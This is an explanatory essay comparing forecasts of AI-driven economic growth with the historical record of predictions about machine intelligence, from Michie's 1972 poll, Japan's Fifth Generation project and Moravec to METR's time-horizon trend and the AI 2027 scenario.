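Suppose AI takes over 90% of all work at almost no cost, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Everyone can then move to the remaining 10%, which raises output tenfold. After that, the number of people and their productivity limit growth again. This bottleneck rules out infinite output but still allows a tenfold rise, which amounts to growth of 8% a year over 30 years or 26% a year over ten.

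*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI, reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow adoption. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive on their own, but that nobody can yet be highly confident of explosive growth. Regulation seems the strongest objection, because governments in several countries stopped or slowed nuclear power even though the technology worked. However, competition between countries would discourage governments from restricting AI.

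In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that the acceleration had begun. He reasoned that if machines were replacing workers, productivity should be growing faster, capital's share of income should be rising, and information technology should make up a growing share of the economy. Most of his tests on American data came out negative. Productivity growth had slowed, and capital's share had risen so gradually that extrapolating the trend put any growth explosion around the end of the century or later.

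His data ended before companies began to use generative AI widely. The tests also have the same limit as the three curves, because a hyperbola looks much like an exponential until fairly close to its final date. The tests are therefore good evidence that growth was not exploding in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s.

### Recent estimates of AI's effect on growth

Economists who start from present-day tasks expect a small effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu of MIT multiplies the share of work that AI will take over or assist by the average saving on that work. He takes an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another that it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, productivity rises by

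0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over the whole decade. He expects an even smaller gain in practice, because the remaining tasks are harder to learn. Allowing for extra investment, he puts the increase in output at about 1%.

Other estimates use similar reasoning with different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% larger by 2035. The OECD's 2025 study of the G7 countries found that AI could add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years.

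Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti included automated research in their model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), so growth accelerates. But they also assumed, based on how automation had affected the American economy, that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The tasks people still do therefore limit the gains from automating the others.

| Estimate | Effect on output or productivity | Roughly, per year |
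|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +1% over ten years | 0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton | +1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 points |
| Jones and Tonetti | +4% by 2040, +19% by 2060 | 0.3 points, then 0.7 |
| OECD | +2% to +14% over ten years | 0.2 to 1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | +7% over ten years | 0.7 points |
| Davidson's explosive growth | output doubles in under three years | about 27 points |

The gap between the last row and the others comes mostly from the assumed share of tasks. Acemoglu considers 4.6% of tasks, and his estimate of what AI could do dates from 2023. Multiplying half of all tasks by a 40% saving instead gives a 20% gain, or 1.8% a year for ten years. Davidson considers machines that can do everything. Acemoglu's method can't handle that case because it works only for changes small enough to leave the rest of the economy much as it was. So the two sides could both be right about the technology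 they describe, and they disagree mainly about which technology will exist and when.

Bond yields can also indicate whether investors expect growth to speed up. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields tended to fall. Investors therefore don't seem to have taken these releases as signs of an approaching boom, though yields could also have fallen because investors thought a catastrophe had become less likely, or because they expected the gains to go to other people.

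It will take a long time to tell from output figures which forecast is right. World growth often varies by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, while Jones and Tonetti's acceleration adds about 0.3 points a year up to 2040. For most of that time, it would be hard to distinguish from Acemoglu's estimate, chance variation, or the start of a much sharper acceleration.

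## Machine intelligence: forecasts made then and forecasts made now

How far AI could speed up growth depends on what it will be able to do and when. Forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s predicted the price of computing well but machine intelligence badly. More recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. AI has progressed faster than expert panels expected but more slowly than in the best-known scenario.

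### The 1972 poll

In 1973, Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh published the earliest known survey of when AI would reach human level, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered it in 1972. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The table uses the head counts in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which add up to 63 rather than 67.

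| Years until AI reaches adult human level | Respondents | Share | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 1977 |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | 25% | 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% | after 2022 |

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, treats the answers as upper limits, so that "50" means between 20 and 50 years. On that reading, everyone who gave a date was too early. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong, and that the group did not seem especially optimistic. The deadlines for another 20 answers passed in 2022.

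But a respondent who expected to wait 55 years may well have chosen 50, and it is too early to judge that forecast. The best AI systems of late 2026 do better than most adults at mathematics and programming. They are less dependable on long, loosely defined work, and robots are still much worse than people at ordinary chores. Whether this amounts to adult human level depends on which tasks count, and Michie did not define the term.

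Researchers of the time were more cautious than their reputation suggests. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. People still repeat the quotation, but Minsky denied saying it. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had started Stanford's AI project, expected to wait "five to 500 years". Some were optimistic, though. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine far more intelligent than any human by 1994, give or take ten years.

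One question in the poll was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Michie thought that complete working models of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, were not very far off. He was more perceptive about which tasks would be hard. Apollo's computer could guide a spacecraft to the moon with fairly simple equations, but a robot going down to the tobacconist's might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked. He argued that people underestimate the difficulty of such errands because they have practised them all their lives. He also identified generalising from examples as the ability researchers understood least. Progress on that problem has driven most of AI's gains since 2012.

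Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only collect opinions. In the two best-known efforts of the 1980s, Japan's government tried to do better by setting engineering targets, and the roboticist Hans Moravec by extending a trend.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge. In *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) told American readers that in the 1990s these machines would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and learn. The book also predicted that the machines would make professionals and clerks more productive "by orders of magnitude", and that Japan might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world by the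 mid-1990s.

The official target was much narrower. An overview by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, reprinted in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), gives the goal as a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is one step of reasoning from known facts and rules. The planners allowed ten years.

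The project took 11 years and cost about 54 billion yen. An American scientist complained to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the machine on show had only 64 processors. According to ICOT, the largest machine at the end of the project had 512. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor could make about 200,000 inferences a second, so 512 would just reach the bottom of the target range. Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach the top of the range by about 2000.

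The engineers came reasonably close to their hardware target, and ICOT declared that the project had achieved its initial goal. But a June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer companies wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

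The two verdicts differ because the project was judged against different promises. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, argued that the public had mistaken a broad vision for the project's final targets. He put the project's economic impact so far at close to zero, but thought this was the wrong test for basic research. The public's mistake was partly understandable, since people involved in the project had encouraged the broad vision, and it was why other governments took notice.

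Much of that vision came true, about 25 to 30 years late and by another method. Early plans included recognising continuous speech with 95% accuracy. In 2017, Microsoft researchers reported about that accuracy on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. They used neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples, whereas ICOT's researchers had chosen logical rules and special computers to run them. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the special ones lost their appeal, and ICOT spent its last two years adapting its software to run on ordinary machines. As of late 2026, no country's statistics show the hundredfold rise in office workers' productivity that was forecast.

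### Moravec's calculation

Muehlhauser found only three forecasts made from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI in a collection of published predictions he examined. Moravec made two of them and the AI researcher David Waltz made the third. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with the excitement over Japan.

Moravec set out his method in *Mind Children* (1988) and summarised it in *The Universal Robot*. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it best. It detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs did the same job. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match it. Scaling this up to the whole brain by number of nerve cells gave 10 trillion calculations a second, or as much as 10,000 of the best supercomputers of the time could do.

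The last step was to calculate when that much computing would become affordable:

years to wait = *D* × log₂(*R* / *P*)

Here *R* is the computing power needed, *P* is the computing power the same money buys today, and *D* is the number of years computing power per dollar takes to double. Moravec expected 10 trillion calculations a second to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. The price would fall 10,000-fold in 20 years, so *D* is about 1.5. At that rate, a 10,000-fold shortfall in 1988 would take 13.3 doublings, or 20 years, to close.

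Even if the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date this calculation gives is only five years later. He twice raised his estimate tenfold, as he describes in Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The table compares his successive hardware forecasts with approximate outcomes.

| Forecast made | Calculations per second needed | Hardware forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
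| 1974 | 1 trillion | about ten years, for a few billion dollars | nobody tried |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | about 20 years, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories | 1996, at an American weapons laboratory |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million before 2010 | about $6 million in 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 by 2030 | about $500 in 2020 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 by about 2030 | about $2,000 in 2025, for the graphics card alone |

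The 2004 machine was a set of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech had linked together. The $500 machines of 2020 were games consoles. Their quoted speed is a theoretical maximum that they approach only when doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, so using it favors Moravec's forecast. Even if their useful speed was only a tenth of the quoted one, his own trend would close the gap by 2025, five years before the date he forecast. *Mind Children* was an excellent forecast of hardware, though a little too cautious.

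Moravec's date for intelligent machines is harder to grade. His book gave 2010 as the date for an affordable supercomputer, though the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), treated the book as a failed forecast of human-level AI by that year. A heading in the book reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, and Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Readers still disagree about whether the 2028 date refers to machines as clever as people or only to cheap enough computers. By 1999, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The 2028, 2038 and 2050 dates have not yet passed, but the change to 2050 suggests that he had lost some confidence in the earlier two.

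### Did ability follow hardware?

Moravec's calculation predicts when machines will become intelligent only if their abilities improve in step with hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. McCarthy thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that researchers lacked the right ideas.

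Moravec's evidence was that AI researchers used computers of about the same speed, a million instructions a second, from the 1950s until 1990. The machines became cheaper but not faster, because the field could never afford a supercomputer. By the mid-1990s researchers had computers a hundred times faster, and robots began to drive long distances. The rise of neural networks is stronger evidence for his view. Researchers had known the basic method since the 1980s, but it began to outperform other methods decisively around 2012, once they could train large networks on graphics chips.

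However, supercomputers had reached Moravec's 10 trillion calculations a second by 2004, and nobody could make them think. People first had to invent better neural networks and collect enormous amounts of text and images. Moravec's estimate also covered only the computation needed to run a brain, not to train it. At his rate, a brain performs about 10²² calculations in its first 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵, some 2,000 times as many, to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and GPT-4 still made mistakes few adults would make.

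McCarthy was therefore wrong that the computers of the 1970s were sufficient, and Moravec underestimated what was needed besides computing power. His trend gave an earliest plausible date for intelligent machines, but how long after that date they would arrive depended on discoveries that could not be predicted from computer prices.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil combined trends with looser judgement in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the late 1980s and published in 1990. He extended the rising ratings of chess programs and concluded that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. Kurzweil had decades of ratings for programs that already played well, whereas Simon had almost nothing to extrapolate.

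Kurzweil also expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. A judge in this test exchanges messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a machine for five minutes each. The judges took the AI model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A longer test with expert judges would be harder, but Kurzweil's range will probably contain the right date for any reasonable version of the test. He took little risk in making the forecast because the range is so wide.

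### Extending measured trends

Forecasters today can measure something closer to ability than computing speed. METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

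Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

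The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. The next table projects the horizon forward at each rate, starting from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
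|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | early 2028 | late 2029 |

These dates illustrate the method, and they have the same weakness as Moravec's. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the results. An AI system that completes half of the year-long tasks of this kind might still fail at a job in which the goals change and colleagues disagree. Moravec had to assume that computing power would turn into intelligence. Using METR's trend to predict when work will be automated requires a smaller assumption, that success on software tasks will carry over to all other work, but nobody has measured well whether it does.

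### Expert panels

Researchers still ask experts for dates, now usually with probabilities attached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey one year earlier. In Japan's Delphi surveys, by contrast, the expected dates for cancer treatments kept moving later.

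The wording of the question made an even larger difference. The organisers also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. A machine that is better and cheaper than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. They were 69 years apart, which suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute found that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests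 of AI ability.

The same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, which is a reason to expect AGI earlier than they predicted. It is unclear how much earlier, because an AI system can master a test long before it can do the job.

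### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was written by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, with Lifland and three co-authors. It describes the next few years almost month by month. In the story, a leading AI company automates its programming in early 2027 and then its research, and by the end of that year it has systems far more capable than any human. They presented this as a scenario, and Kokotajlo's own median forecast was a year later. But it gives many dates and quantities, so it is much easier to check than Kahn's scenarios.

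The AI Futures Project later graded the early part of its own scenario. It first found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised that estimate to about 75%. For example, it had predicted that coding agents would score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% that summer.

If AI kept to 65% of the predicted pace, the events predicted for December 2027 would happen in about May 2029. At 75%, they would happen in autumn 2028. These delays are 54% and 33% of the lead time, so the forecast would fail Mullins's test in both cases, because the test allows a delay of up to 30%. The forecast would still be far more accurate than those most of the Japanese experts made for technologies 20 years ahead.

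The grades call for some caution because the forecasters marked their own work and had to average very different quantities, such as test scores and company revenue. The grades also cover only the easier part of the scenario, which mostly continues existing trends up to 2026. The scenario's most important claim is that progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research, and a steady 75% up to that point would be little evidence of whether it will.

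### Which lessons carry over

So far, extending trends has predicted AI progress better than expert opinion has. Moravec's price trend and Kurzweil's chess ratings did better than Simon's guess or the 1972 poll, and recent trends in test scores have done better than the institute's panels. But those successes were for quantities that forecasters had measured. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's approach and added the computing needed for training, which he had left out. Her central estimate for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Yudkowsky objected that better methods keep changing how much computing is necessary, so forecasters can learn little from the brain. A forecaster can allow for better methods by adding a second trend, as Cotra did, but the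 result then depends on two uncertain rates.

The choice of reference period also matters as much as it did for world output, but this time the recent trend has given the better forecast. In 1975 the long-run average was a better guide to future output than the recent boom. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months, the rate METR then gave for the period since 2019, would have produced a horizon of 3.6 hours by March 2026. Doubling every four months would have produced 9.5 hours, which is closer to the horizon of at least 16 hours that METR measured. The old record is therefore a reason to try several periods, but it doesn't show which one will give the best forecast.

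Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that companies will take decades to reorganise around it, as factories did with electricity, and that safety rules will slow its use where mistakes are dangerous. This fits the record of video telephones and supersonic airliners. AI researchers have long known about the gap between invention and use. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked experts for separate dates for prototypes and for commercial versions.

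People have taken up chatbots much faster than they took up electricity, because they already had phones and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates the change. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The lesson about adoption looks sound for hospitals and government offices, but it is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research at once.

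Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this exception will decide the outcome. If AI speeds up AI research, past growth rates will be too low a guide. One version of their forecasting model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total for all the doublings, including the first, is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 months

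and the horizon becomes infinite after a little over three years. A physicist who blogs as titotal objected in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025) that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years from almost any starting point, so the assumption does most of the work. This is the same problem as von Foerster's population formula. Lifland and his colleagues have a reason for the assumption, however. Someone who can manage a two-year project needs few new skills to manage a four-year one, so later doublings may well be easier than earlier ones.

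The data don't yet show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. From a 16-hour horizon, year-long tasks are 28 months away with a constant doubling time of four months and 21 months away with the shrinking one. The uncertainty about the current doubling time is larger than that difference.

Population forecasts provide even less guidance, because AI has no equivalent of population momentum beyond the chips and data centres that companies have already ordered. Many AI forecasts look only two to five years ahead, but this makes up for less than it seems to, because so much can change in that time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, which would take the world economy about 140 years at 3% growth a year. If the true doubling time is six months, the two-year forecast is four times too high, although the horizon reaches the forecast level only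 a year late. Short lead times mainly help by exposing mistakes quickly. Kokotajlo's team could correct its forecast within a year, while most forecasters of the 1970s never checked theirs.

Forecasts can also change what governments do, and the Fifth Generation is a clearer example than *Global 2000*. Bibel called several large research programmes in the United States and Europe a direct consequence of the project. *The New York Times* reported that American companies formed one of them, a research consortium in Texas, in response to fears that Japan would leapfrog the American computer industry. The US Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent systems partly for the same reason. Japan did not take the lead, but companies and governments had already spent money because they thought it might. *AI 2027* has also reached senior politicians. Vice President JD Vance said in May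 2025 that he had read it, though that doesn't show that it influenced any decision. Its authors hope governments will prevent the worst of what it describes. If companies slow down because of such warnings, a grader will have to separate that effect from errors about the technology. Slow progress in 2027 would count against the scenario's account of AI research only if companies had kept training new systems as fast as *AI 2027* assumed.
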